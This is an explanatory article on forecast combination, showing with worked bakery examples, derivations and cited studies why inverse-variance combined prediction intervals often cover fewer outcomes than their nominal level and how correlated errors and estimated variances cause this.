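# Why combined forecast intervals often cover too few outcomes, and how to check them by leaving one case out

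## What is a combined forecast interval, and what does it promise?

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one. Economists average the growth forecasts of many institutions, epidemiologists pool rival models of an epidemic, and retailers and energy companies combine demand forecasts. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, calculated that 13.8% of the forecasting papers from 2021 dealt with the subject. Their review also concluded that a combined forecast is, on average, substantially more accurate than the forecasts that go into it.

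A combined forecast interval is a range around a merged forecast, with a stated probability of containing the outcome. Inverse-variance weighting, the standard method for merging forecasts, makes this range narrower than the range around any of the input forecasts. On new cases, the combined range often contains the outcome less frequently than the stated probability implies.

Suppose a bakery owner must decide on Friday how many trays of ten loaves to bake for Saturday. From past sales, the owner forecasts a demand of 20 trays. The errors of such forecasts have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 2 trays, and so a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 4. A single number is not much help, because the owner loses money on unsold bread and loses customers when the shelves are empty. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, describes the same two risks for a sales manager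 who insists on one target figure. The owner therefore also forecasts a range, with a 95% probability that demand will be between 16.1 and 23.9 trays.

That range is a predictive interval, a range meant to contain a future outcome with a stated probability. (Many authors, including Chatfield, write "prediction interval".) The stated probability, here 95%, is called the nominal level. The usual formula, which Chatfield gives in general form, is the forecast plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation of its error. The multiple is 1.96 for a nominal level of 95% and 1.28 for 80%, so the same forecast gives an 80% interval of 17.4 to 22.6 trays. Both multiples come from the normal distribution (the bell curve), so the formula assumes that forecast errors follow that distribution. It also assumes that the forecast is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

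Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. If the owner issues a 95% interval for each of 100 Saturdays and demand falls inside 88 of them, coverage is 88%, which is under-coverage because it is below the nominal level. A single miss doesn't prove under-coverage, since even a perfect 95% interval misses one time in twenty on average. The stated probability also applies to one outcome at a time. Chatfield warns that a forecaster who gives a separate 95% interval for each month of the coming year has much more than a 5% chance of missing at least once. If misses were independent across the twelve months, the chance would be 46%.

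The owner's count of Saturdays is fair only if it uses held-out cases, which are cases whose outcomes nobody used to build the forecast being tested. A formula tuned to last year's sales will fit those sales closely. Chatfield distinguishes a fitted model's residuals (its misses on the data used to fit it) from its errors on later data, and notes that the later errors typically have a larger variance, sometimes much larger.

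A forecaster's intervals are calibrated if their coverage on held-out cases matches their nominal level. Calibrated intervals can still be too wide to be useful. Suppose a rival baker ignores the weather and the day of the week, and every day quotes the range that contained 95% of the past year's daily sales, say 8 to 32 trays. Those intervals may be calibrated, but they are too wide to plan a Saturday's baking around. Statisticians call the narrowness of a forecast's range its sharpness, and Wang and colleagues list it beside calibration as a criterion for choosing a way to combine forecasts. Calibration comes first, and among calibrated intervals, narrower ones are better.

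### Outcomes and fixed quantities

A predictive interval is easy to confuse with a confidence interval, which is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity. The bakery's average Saturday demand is such a quantity while trade stays steady. Suppose the owner's records of 100 Saturdays have a mean of 20 trays, and demand on a single Saturday has a standard deviation of 2 trays. The mean of 100 records then has a standard deviation of 2/√100, or 0.2 trays, so a 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 19.6 to 20.4 trays.

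Next Saturday's demand will differ from the average because of things like rain or a school fair. Weisstein explains in *Prediction Interval*, an entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, that a prediction interval has to allow for the random variation of the future observation as well as for uncertainty in the estimated parameters. For the bakery, the two variances add up to 4 + 0.04 = 4.04, so the standard deviation is 2.01 trays and the 95% interval runs from 16.1 to 23.9, as before. If the owner used the confidence interval to predict demand, demand would fall inside it on only about 15 Saturdays in 100.

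More data increases the difference in width between the two intervals. With 10,000 Saturdays on record, the confidence interval would shrink to 0.04 trays either side of the mean. The predictive interval would hardly narrow, because almost all of its width comes from irreducible noise, the part of an outcome's variation that no available forecast can predict.

Chatfield points out that some textbooks call a range for a future value a confidence interval, but he prefers a separate term because a future value is still random when the forecaster makes the forecast.

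### Deriving the weights

The bakery now has three forecasts for the same Saturday. A statistical model of past sales predicts 20 trays, with an error standard deviation of 2. The shop manager predicts 23, with a standard deviation of 3, and the flour supplier predicts 22, with a standard deviation of 6.

*The Combination of Forecasts* (Granger 2001, a reprint of a 1969 paper he wrote with John Bates) advises against keeping only the model's forecast if the owner wants the best possible forecast, since the discarded forecast "nearly always contains some useful independent information". If the three errors are independent, a plain average has an error variance of (4 + 9 + 36)/9, or 5.4, and so a standard deviation of 2.3 trays. That is worse than the model alone, so the supplier's forecast needs less weight than it gets in a plain average.

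How much less is a question with an exact answer. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan, in *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, the notes to a course on forecasting, derive it for unbiased forecasts with independent errors. Write y for the outcome, xᵢ for forecast number i, eᵢ = xᵢ − y for its error and σᵢ² for the variance of that error. The combined forecast is a weighted average of the xᵢ, with weights wᵢ that sum to 1. Because they sum to 1, the combined forecast is also unbiased, and its error is the same weighted average of the individual errors:

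w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − y = w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ

The variance of this combined error has two parts:

(the sum of wᵢ²σᵢ² over all forecasts) + (the sum of wᵢwⱼ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all ordered pairs of different forecasts)

The covariance Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) is positive when two errors tend to rise and fall together, and zero when they are independent. Assuming independence therefore removes the whole second part, and no later step in the derivation restores it. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan themselves doubt this assumption, writing that most errors are not independent in practice.

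What remains is to make V = w₁²σ₁² + … + wₙ²σₙ² as small as possible while the weights still sum to 1. Imagine moving a sliver of weight, δ, from forecast j to forecast i. To a first approximation V changes by 2δ(wᵢσᵢ² − wⱼσⱼ²). At the minimum no such move can help, so wᵢσᵢ² must be the same number for every forecast. Call that number c. (Steinhardt and Jagadeesan reach the same condition with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for minimising under a constraint.) Each weight is then c/σᵢ², in other words proportional to one over the variance, and since the weights sum to 1,

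c = 1 / (1/σ₁² + … + 1/σₙ²)

V equals c, because each of its terms wᵢ²σᵢ² equals wᵢ × c and the weights sum to 1. This is the claimed variance, the error variance that the combination formula gives. It equals the true variance of the combined error if the forecasts are unbiased, their stated variances are correct and their errors are independent.

For the bakery the arithmetic is short.

| Forecast | Trays | Standard deviation | 1/variance | Weight |
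|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales model | 20 | 2 | 9/36 | 9/14 |
| Manager | 23 | 3 | 4/36 | 4/14 |
| Supplier | 22 | 6 | 1/36 | 1/14 |

The combined forecast is 21 trays. Its claimed variance is 36/14, about 2.57, so its standard deviation is about 1.60 trays, compared with 2 trays for the best input. The 95% interval runs from 17.9 to 24.1 trays, a width of 6.3 trays, compared with 7.8 for the sales model alone.

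Although the supplier's forecast is poor, it still lowers the combined standard deviation, which would be 1.66 without it. Every extra forecast adds a positive term to the sum of 1/variance, so under this formula the claimed variance always falls and ends up below the variance of the best input. When n forecasts all have the same variance, the claimed variance is that variance divided by n. Combining four such forecasts therefore gives an interval half as wide as a single forecast's, and combining a hundred gives one a tenth as wide.

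The claimed variance does not depend on the forecasts. If the manager had predicted 35 trays instead of 23, the centre of the interval would have moved to about 24.4, but its width would have stayed the same. The formula uses the three sources' stated variances unchanged, however much their forecasts disagree.

Weights can differ somewhat from the best ones without adding much to the combined standard deviation. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan find weights proportional to 1/variance "a bit too aggressive" for real forecasts and lean towards weights proportional to 1/standard deviation. In the bakery example, those would be 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. With independent errors, the combined standard deviation would be 1.73 trays, only 8% above the minimum. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan are not confident in this adjustment, because under some assumptions dependent errors call for even more weight on the most precise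 forecast.

An error in the claimed variance matters more, because it directly changes coverage. An owner who quotes a 95% interval of 17.9 to 24.1 trays is assuming that the combined error has a standard deviation of 1.60. If the standard deviation were really 2, the same interval would contain the outcome only 88% of the time.

### From measurements to forecasts

People averaged measurements long before they combined forecasts, and they took a long time to understand the role of independence. Stigler (1996), in *Statistics and the Question of Standards*, describes the Trial of the Pyx, a test of the London Mint's coins that began around 1150. Officials weighed many coins together, perhaps a hundred at a time, and allowed some deviation from the standard weight. They set the allowance for the whole batch by multiplying the allowance for one coin by the number of coins. But independent errors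 partly cancel, so the spread of a total grows only with the square root of the number of coins. The allowance for a hundred coins was therefore ten times too large, and Stigler finds limited evidence that masters of the mint learned to profit from it.

The weights came much later. The French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805, after developing it to calculate the length of the metre from a survey of the meridian through Paris. According to Stigler, Legendre's method contained no probability and gave no measure of its accuracy. Carl Friedrich Gauss added both in 1809, along with weighted analyses. His final justification of the method used the principle of minimal variance, which is also the principle behind the bakery's weights. Sheynin (2014), in *Addenda to the Paper C.F. Gauss and the Method of Least Squares*, dates this justification to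 1823 and 1828. Metrologists, the scientists of measurement, often use the same weights and the same claimed variance to pool results from several laboratories. The model behind this practice, described in *Statistical Interpretation of Key Comparison Reference Value and Degrees of Equivalence*, treats each laboratory's result as the true value plus an independent error.

Even for single measurements, stated uncertainties have sometimes been too small. Stigler recalls a 1968 address in which the statistician Jack Youden compared 15 successive measurements of the astronomical unit, roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun. None fell within the range given with the one before it. Each new measurement had its own error, so this is not an exact measure of coverage, but it is hard to explain why every one missed by those errors alone.

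Clemen's (1989) review, *Combining forecasts*, traces the idea to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who derived a formula for combining two estimates in 1818 but judged it unusable because nobody knew the distribution of the errors. Clemen adds that the forecasting researchers of the early 1970s seem to have developed the idea largely on their own, without knowing the earlier statistical literature.

Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, credits the 1969 paper by Bates and Granger with the first general analysis of combining forecasts, although a 1963 article by George Barnard had already given an example in which the simple average of two forecasts beat both of them. Bates and Granger took two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and weighted each set according to its past errors. They found that the composite could have a lower mean squared error (the average of the squared errors, which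 for an unbiased forecast equals the variance) than either set alone. Their optimal weight minimises the variance of the combined error for a pair of forecasts, and Paul Newbold and Granger extended it to larger groups in 1974. The general solution allows for correlated errors and reduces to inverse-variance weights when the correlations are zero.

Forecasting has a different kind of target from measurement. A meridian arc has a fixed length, so if surveyors measure it with independent errors, their pooled interval, a confidence interval, can rightly shrink towards zero width as measurements are added. Saturday's demand does not exist yet, and the same rain will throw off every forecast of it. If the owner combined a hundred forecasts, each with a standard deviation of 2 trays, the formula would give a claimed standard deviation of 0.2 trays. The 95% interval would be about 0.8 trays wide,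 as narrow as the confidence interval for average Saturday demand, even though demand on a single Saturday still has all of its irreducible noise.

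## Why does the formula fail when forecasts share their errors?

The combination formula gets the interval's width wrong because it leaves out the covariances between the forecasts' errors. If the errors tend to rise and fall together, the combined forecast's true variance is larger than the calculated one and the interval is too narrow.

### The size of the missing part

The error correlation between forecasts i and j, written rᵢⱼ, measures how closely their errors move together, on a scale from −1 (in opposite directions) to 1 (in step). The covariance of the two errors equals rᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ. With the covariances back in place, the true variance of a weighted average is

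(the sum of wᵢ²σᵢ² over all forecasts) + (the sum of wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ over all ordered pairs of different forecasts)

*When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026), a study of cost estimates for software projects, arranges the same terms in a matrix. Each forecast's mean squared error is on the diagonal, and the shared error is in the other entries. Weights based on the inverse of the mean squared error, which are the inverse-variance weights when forecasts are unbiased, use only the diagonal and so ignore the shared error.

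The formula becomes much simpler for m equally good forecasts, each with error variance σ², if every pair has the same error correlation r. All the weights are then 1/m. Each forecast contributes σ²/m² by itself, which adds up to the claimed variance, σ²/m. There are also m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each one contributes rσ²/m². The total is

true variance = (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

so the claimed variance is too small by the factor 1 + (m − 1)r. Ten forecasts with a correlation of only 0.2 already give a factor of 2.8. As forecasts are added, the claimed variance shrinks towards zero, but the true variance levels off at rσ².

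If the errors are normally distributed, this factor determines the coverage. A 95% interval extends 1.96 claimed standard deviations either side of the forecast. The true standard deviation is the claimed one multiplied by the square root of the factor, so the interval extends only 1.96/√(1 + (m − 1)r) true standard deviations either side. Its coverage is the probability that a normal error falls within that many standard deviations of zero.

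| Forecasts combined (m) | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 93% | 89% | 86% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 74% | 66% |
| 10 | 95% | 76% | 60% | 51% |
| 20 | 95% | 63% | 45% | 37% |
| 50 | 95% | 45% | 30% | 24% |

In every column with a positive correlation, coverage falls as m grows. Extra forecasts reduce the combined forecast's error a little, but they narrow the interval far faster.

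Real forecasts differ in quality, and some pairs are more alike than others, but this doesn't matter much for simple averages. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) proved in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* that the same expression holds for any panel of unbiased forecasts whose error variances and covariances stay stable over time. In their version, σ² is the average variance, r is the average covariance divided by the average variance, and the result is the mean squared error averaged over all possible groups of m forecasts from the panel. When m is the size of the whole panel, there is only one such group, so the expression is exact for the panel's average.

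### Independent forecasters, correlated errors

Forecasters generally share errors even when they work separately, with different data and methods, because each forecast's error is its distance from the same outcome, and that outcome contains irreducible noise. Working separately can remove the problem when the forecasters are instead measuring a fixed quantity.

Write the outcome as y = s + n, where s is the part that a perfect forecaster could predict and n is irreducible noise with variance 1. Five forecasters each predict s with an error of their own, so forecast i is s + uᵢ. Their own errors uᵢ have variance 1 and are completely independent of one another and of the noise. The error of forecast i is then

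eᵢ = (s + uᵢ) − (s + n) = uᵢ − n

Each forecast's error has variance 1 + 1 = 2. The errors of any two forecasts share only n, so their covariance is the variance of n, which is 1, and their correlation is 1/2. The errors are correlated even though no forecaster has copied another or made a mistake in method.

Inverse-variance weighting gives each forecast a weight of 1/5 and calculates a variance of 2/5 = 0.4. The average error is the average of the five uᵢ, minus n. Averaging cuts the variance of the forecasters' own errors from 1 to 0.2, but n is the same in all five, so its variance of 1 remains. The true variance is therefore 1.2, three times the calculated value, matching the factor 1 + 4 × 0.5. The 95% interval reaches 1.24 either side of the combined forecast when it should reach 2.15, so it covers only about 74% of outcomes. An 80% interval covers about 54%.

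The claimed variance of 0.4 is also impossible, because it is below the irreducible noise of 1. Even someone who knew s exactly would have an error variance of 1, and an interval of 1.24 either side of s would contain the outcome only 78% of the time. In this example, the claimed variance falls below the noise once there are three forecasts, since 2/3 is less than 1.

Better forecasters make the problem worse. If each forecaster's own error variance were 0.25 instead of 1, the total variance would be 1.25 and the error correlation would be 1/1.25 = 0.8. Combining five such forecasts would give a claimed variance of 0.25 but a true variance of 1.05, so the 95% interval would cover 66% of outcomes. When the forecasters' own errors are independent, the error correlation equals the noise's share of the error variance, so it approaches 1 as the forecasts approach the best possible.

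The forecasts don't reveal the noise n, because it cancels out of the difference between any two of them, leaving uᵢ − uⱼ. Five forecasts that agree closely may all be near s, but their agreement doesn't show how far y will land from s. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, likewise split forecast errors into shocks common to all forecasters and shocks particular to each one. They showed that uncertainty equals the disagreement among forecasters plus the perceived variability of the future common shocks. In the example, each of these parts is 1, and they add up to each forecast's variance of 2.

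The same calculation works for the bakery's three unequal forecasts, which have standard deviations of 2, 3 and 6 trays. Suppose that rain, school fairs and other unpredictable things add a variance of 3 to the error of every forecast. The sales model, with a total variance of 4, is then close to the best possible, and every pair of errors has a covariance of 3. The squares of the weights 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14 add up to 1/2, so the products of different weights add up to the other 1/2, and the covariance term missing from the formula is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. The true variance is 2.57 + 1.5 = 4.07, which is a standard deviation of 2.02 trays instead of the 1.60 given by the formula.

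That is slightly worse than the sales model alone. The owner has narrowed the interval without gaining accuracy, so it covers 88% of Saturdays. Even the best weights, with about 84% on the sales model, would only reduce the standard deviation to 1.96.

### Data, methods and other people's forecasts

Irreducible noise alone makes forecast errors correlated. Several things that forecasters have in common can raise the correlation further by making their own errors similar too.

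The clearest source of shared errors is shared data. Zeckhauser's *Combining Overlapping Information* (1971) considers two investigators who draw samples of 30 and 40 observations from the same population to estimate its mean. Ten observations are in both samples, but nobody knows which ten. Treating the samples as independent would give a total of 70 observations. Zeckhauser calculates an effective sample of about 54.5, which is less than even the 60 distinct observations because the investigators can't identify and remove the duplicates. If they used the inverse-variance formula anyway, their 95% confidence interval would cover the population mean about 92% of the time. This is a mild failure compared with those in the table above. The population mean is fixed, so there is no outcome noise to add, and the overlap is the only source of correlation.

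Forecasters who use the same methods tend to miss in the same direction. *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, an article on how to choose the members of a forecasting panel, sorts forecasters into types and assumes that errors covary more within a type than between types. Most members of a small group should belong to the most accurate type, but a large group should draw mostly on the type whose members' errors covary least with one another, even if that type is less accurate.

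Forecasts can also share errors because forecasters read each other's work. Suppose that two analysts, Ana and Ben, start with independent errors of variance 1, leaving irreducible noise aside. Ben reads Ana's forecast before publishing, and publishes the average of hers and his own. His published error has a variance of 0.5. A third person who doesn't know this sees variances of 1 and 0.5, gives Ana a weight of 1/3 and Ben 2/3, and claims a variance of 0.33. But Ana's original forecast now counts twice, once directly and once through Ben's, for a total weight of 2/3. The true variance is 4/9 + 1/9 = 0.56, which is worse than Ben's forecast alone, and the 95% interval covers 87% of outcomes.

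In practice the correlations are often high. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, collected forecasts of US gross national product for 1971 to 1982 from four major econometric models (Wharton, Chase, DRI and the Bureau of Economic Analysis). They had error correlations for six pairs of models at four horizons, for both nominal and real GNP, and all 48 lay between 0.82 and 0.96. If the four models were equally accurate, a 95% interval from the independence formula would cover about 70% of outcomes at those correlations.

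Errors can also offset each other, and the formula then overstates the variance. *Combined Forecasts* (Blair, Leonard and Elsheimer, 2012) gives an example from oil production in the Gulf of Mexico. Production changed abruptly from about August 2005, and one of the paper's two models then forecast too high while the other forecast too low. Over a six-month test, the plain average had a mean percentage error of 7.8%, compared with 18.7% for the better model. This happens only when the forecasters' own errors are large and opposed. If the noise variance is at least as large as each forecaster's own error variance, as in the five-forecast example, the total correlation cannot be negative.

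### How many forecasts are there really?

The correlation factor has a more intuitive form. If m independent forecasts have a combined variance of σ²/m, then m correlated forecasts with a combined variance of (σ²/m)(1 + (m − 1)r) are worth as much as

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the effective number of forecasts. In the five-forecast example it is 5/3, or about 1.7. Ten forecasts with the same correlation would be worth 1.8 and fifty would be worth 1.96. However many there are, the number never passes 1/r, which here is 2.

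The idea grew out of a model in Winkler (1981), *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*. Winkler treated the forecast errors as jointly normal, with zero means and a full covariance matrix. A decision maker who starts with no opinion then gets a normal distribution for the outcome, centred on a weighted average of the forecasts. Its variance is one over the sum of all the entries in the inverse of the covariance matrix. If all m forecasts have the same error variance σ² and every pair of errors has the same correlation r, the model gives the plain average with variance (σ²/m)(1 + (m − 1)r). Winkler noted that the result is "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence". For five forecasts with error variance 2, the combined variance is 0.4 at r = 0, 0.72 at r = 0.2 and 1.68 at r = 0.8.

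Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, then found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on its precision (one over the variance) "tend to be remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, set out to explain this surprising result intuitively. Adding an expert who is correlated with the existing ones usually adds very little information. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, also derived an equivalent number of independent sources, exactly in some cases and as upper and lower bounds in others.

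Using forecasts from 1968 to 2023 in the quarterly US Survey of Professional Forecasters, Diebold and colleagues estimated an average error correlation of 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth, depending on the horizon, and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. The survey has had about forty participants since 1990. At the shortest horizon, forty growth forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and forty inflation forecasters about 1.7. How much of the correlation is noise that nobody could have predicted and how much is a shared mistake can't be determined from the survey.

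The independence formula makes the interval far too narrow. A single forecaster's error for growth in that quarter has a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points (the growth rates are annualised). For the average of forty forecasts, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.68 points, but the true figure is about 3.9. A nominal 95% interval based on 0.68 would cover about 27% of outcomes. That percentage is rough, because it assumes normal errors and the sample includes the extreme quarters of 2020, but no plausible adjustment would bring it near 95%.

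### Good weights, wrong width

People still assume independence despite numbers like these, partly because the assumption often produces good point forecasts. Clemen and Winkler tested several ways of combining their four GNP models on forecasts they had not used for fitting. Weights that ignored the correlations had, on average, a 17% lower mean squared error than weights that used correlations estimated from the previous 20 quarters, and did about as well as a simple average.

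The estimated correlations made the combined forecast unstable because, when errors are this similar, small changes in the estimates lead to huge positive and negative weights. In one case, with correlations estimated from only five quarters, the four models forecast growth between 3.3% and 8.5%, but the combined forecast was −9.0%. Actual growth was 6.8%.

So the independence assumption can still be useful for choosing weights even when it is clearly false, as Clemen and Winkler said it was for their data. When all variances and correlations are equal, the best weights are 1/m whatever the value of r, so the correlation affects only the width of the interval. A forecaster can therefore find the problem only by checking the interval itself, not the accuracy of the combined point forecast.

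If the forecasts differ in quality, shared errors can also make the weights worse. In the simulations of *Governed Human-AI Prioritization Under Uncertainty* (2026), weighting by inverse mean squared error gave a mean absolute error 42% below that of the best single estimator when the errors were independent. The advantage shrank to 15% at a correlation of 0.4 and 4% at 0.6. At 0.8 the combination was 5% worse than the best single estimator, much like the bakery's combination of three forecasts. A regression that accounted for the shared errors put more weight on the strongest estimators and was still 2% better than the best single one.

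### The same mistake in machine learning and in software

Machine learning also uses inverse-variance weighting. A Gaussian process is a method that fits an unknown function to data and gives a variance for its prediction at every point. The computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of observations, so for large datasets researchers split the data among many small Gaussian processes, called experts, and merge their predictions. One way to merge them is to multiply the experts' probability densities. The product of several normal densities is proportional to another normal density, whose precision is the sum of the experts' precisions and whose centre is their precision-weighted average, exactly as in the inverse-variance formula.

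Deisenroth and Ng (2015), in *Distributed Gaussian Processes*, point out that the predicted variance therefore vanishes as experts are added, and that this is worst in regions without data. There, each expert can only return the prior, the assumption about the function that they all started from. If a hundred experts do this, their product has the prior's mean but a hundredth of its variance. Although the experts have seen different data, they all make the same error in such a region, so r = 1 and the combined variance is too small by a factor of m.

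They also tested the effect of the width alone. They predicted the arrival delays of US flights in 2008, with between 4,096 and 32,768 experts, and compared the plain product with a variant that averages the experts' precisions instead of adding them. Both methods give the same central prediction, so they had the same root mean squared error on each of three training sets (28.7, 35.5 and 37.3 minutes). But on a penalty that rises when the outcome falls where the forecast put little probability, the plain product scored 14.1, 26.3 and 17.7, while the averaging variant scored 8.1, 8.6 and 8.7. A few outlying runs contributed to the product's high penalties. The variant isn't calibrated either, since it overstates the variance where data are plentiful.

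Business forecasting software also uses the formula. In *Forecast Combination Models*, a chapter of its forecasting manual, SAS says it computes the standard error of a combined forecast as the square root of the sum of wᵢ²σᵢ², "assuming independence of the prediction errors". On the same page, SAS warns that the errors may be positively correlated in practice, in which case the limits "may be too narrow". The practice goes back at least to SAS (1999), which describes limits computed without the covariance between the errors.

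Blair and colleagues, who worked at SAS, write out the full variance, including the covariance terms, before they describe the program's options. One option estimates the correlations from the models' past errors, over either the whole history or a recent window. Unless the user selects it, the program treats the errors as uncorrelated and omits the covariance terms.

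## What else makes a combined interval too narrow?

Even if forecast errors were independent, a combined interval could still cover too few outcomes. The formula also requires correct variances, unbiased forecasts and known weights. In practice, people estimate the variances and weights from past data, often from few cases, and most of the resulting mistakes make the interval too narrow. To show how large each mistake is, we assume for now that forecast errors are independent.

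### Variances measured on the fitting data

Input variances are often too small because they come from a model's residuals. Suppose the bakery's sales model is the average of 20 past Saturdays. The average minimises the sum of squared distances to those 20 records, so on average the records lie closer to it than to the true mean. If demand on a single Saturday has variance σ², the average squared residual is about (1 − 1/20)σ². The expected squared error on a new Saturday is larger, (1 + 1/20)σ², because the error in the average adds to the variance, as it did with 100 records.

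Each further parameter that a modeller fits by least squares has the same effect. It lowers the average squared residual by σ²/n, where n is the number of cases, and raises the error variance on new cases that resemble the old ones by σ²/n. With 20 cases and 4 fitted parameters, the residual variance is about 0.8σ² and the new-case error variance about 1.2σ². A 95% interval based on the residuals extends 1.75σ either side of the forecast (1.96 × √0.8), but the new-case errors have a standard deviation of 1.10σ (√1.2), so the interval covers about 89% of outcomes. The residual variance also differs from one sample of 20 to the next, which lowers average coverage to 87%.

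The usual correction divides the sum of squared residuals by 16 (cases minus parameters) instead of 20. This makes the estimate of σ² correct on average but still leaves out the error in the parameters, and it raises the two coverage figures only to 93% and 91%. It also requires counting every parameter fitted, and a modeller who tried forty variables and kept the best four has fitted more than four.

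If every stated input variance is two-thirds of its true value, the combined forecast's claimed variance is also two-thirds of what the true input variances would give. When errors are also correlated, the two understatements of variance multiply. The 95% interval in the five-forecast example covers 74% of outcomes, and it would cover only 64% if the stated input variances were two-thirds of the true ones.

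Residual variances also distort the weights. Suppose two models each use 20 cases, one with a single parameter and the other with eight, of which seven are useless. Their residual variances are about 0.95σ² and 0.6σ², so inverse-variance weighting gives the larger model 61% of the weight. On new cases their error variances are 1.05σ² and 1.4σ², so the larger model should get only 43%.

### Forecasters who understate their uncertainty

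Intervals that people and AI systems state by judgement, without calculating residuals, can also be too narrow. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 language models for 90% predictive intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models could search a fixed collection of about 320,000 news articles.

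None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest with 61.5%. If the errors were normal, reaching 90% would have required intervals about a third wider for the best model and nearly twice as wide for the worst. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but most covered less than 65% of answers over 100,000. In a separate test of three models, the shortfall grew as the nominal level rose from 80% to 95%. The gap may have shrunk with the models released since, because newer generations in the benchmark mostly did better than their predecessors.

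These were single forecasts. Merging them by inverse-variance weighting would have meant using input variances at least 40% too small, again assuming normal errors.

A single overconfident forecaster can reduce coverage even more, because the formula gives a large weight to a forecast with a small stated variance. Suppose the bakery's flour supplier, whose errors have a standard deviation of 6 trays, states a standard deviation of 1. The supplier's weight rises from 1/14 to 36/49, or 73%, and the combined forecast's claimed standard deviation falls to 0.86 trays. Its true standard deviation is 4.4 trays, so the 95% interval covers only 30% of Saturdays.

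Cao and Fleet (2014), in *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion*, describe the same danger for Gaussian processes. A slightly wrong model can produce a biased prediction with far too low a variance, which is enough to spoil the product of all the experts. They proposed giving less influence to experts that had learned little from their data about the point being predicted. For UK apartment prices, with 512 experts trained on random subsets, their method and the plain product had almost the same squared error. On a score that penalizes giving the outcome little probability, where lower is better, the plain product got 244 and their method got −0.19. Cao and Fleet attribute the difference to overconfident experts. But their method also makes the experts' influences sum to 1, so it no longer adds up the precisions of all 512, and we can't tell from this comparison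 how much each change contributed.

### The lowest variance estimates get the most weight

Even if the input variances are correct on average, the combined forecast's claimed variance will still be too small, because a variance estimate that comes out low counts for more than one that comes out high.

Suppose two forecasts have independent errors, each with a true variance of 1. Past errors give variance estimates of 0.5 for one and 1.5 for the other, which average to 1. The inverse-variance weights are then 3/4 and 1/4, and the claimed variance of the combined forecast is 1/(1/0.5 + 1/1.5) = 0.375. Its true variance is (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625, compared with 0.5 for equal weights. The noisy estimates therefore make the combined forecast less accurate than a simple average, and its interval too narrow.

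When many forecasts are combined, the claimed variance of the combination is about 1 − 4/ν times its true variance. Here ν is the degrees of freedom of each variance estimated from past errors (roughly, the number of past errors minus the number of fitted parameters). This assumes that the forecasts have normal errors with the same true variance σ². With m forecasts, the best possible combined variance is σ²/m. The combination's claimed variance is about (ν − 2)/ν times this minimum, and its true variance is about (ν − 2)/(ν − 4) times the minimum.

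| Degrees of freedom per forecast | Claimed variance (best possible = 1) | True variance (best possible = 1) | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 87% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 92% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 94% |

Forecasters who use annual or quarterly data often have about ten past errors for each source, which puts them in the upper half of this table. Equal weights, with a variance calculated from the average of the estimates, would avoid the problem entirely here because the forecasts are equally good.

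A recent study seems to contradict the table. Guerre and Wang (2026), in *Aggregating many estimators using estimated weights*, averaged up to 600 simulated independent estimators using weights based on estimated variances. When all the estimators had the same target, the 95% intervals from inverse-variance weighting still covered it more than 94% of the time. With equal weights, coverage was only about 91% at 600 estimators.

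The conditions were much more favourable than in most forecasting. Each estimator used 1,000 observations, so 1 − 4/ν is about 0.996 and the effect in the table almost disappears. The intervals also allowed for differences between the groups of observations, which the plain formula does not. Most importantly, the target was a fixed parameter and not a future outcome, so the estimators shared no irreducible noise. Guerre and Wang's theory also requires the number of estimators to grow more slowly than the number of observations behind each one. A combination of forty forecasts with twenty past errors each is far from meeting that condition.

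### When a low forecast comes with a low variance

Noisy variances cause another problem when they depend on the forecast. In counts of rare events, such as wedding-cake orders in a week, the variance is about equal to the expected number. If one forecaster predicts 1 order, another predicts 4, and each uses the prediction as the variance, the inverse-variance weights are 4/5 and 1/5. The combined forecast is 1.6, while the plain average is 2.5. Lower predictions get more weight, so the combined forecast is biased downwards, and adding forecasts doesn't remove the bias.

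Physicists can get too narrow an interval when they average measurements of rare processes. Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, simulated averages of up to 50 measurements, each with an expected count of 2, weighted by the inverse square of their interval widths. The nominal coverage was 68%. The interval for a single measurement covered the true value 85% of the time, but coverage fell far below 68% as more measurements were averaged. With the true variance in place of the estimates, coverage gradually approached 68%. Porter recommends pooling the original counts instead.

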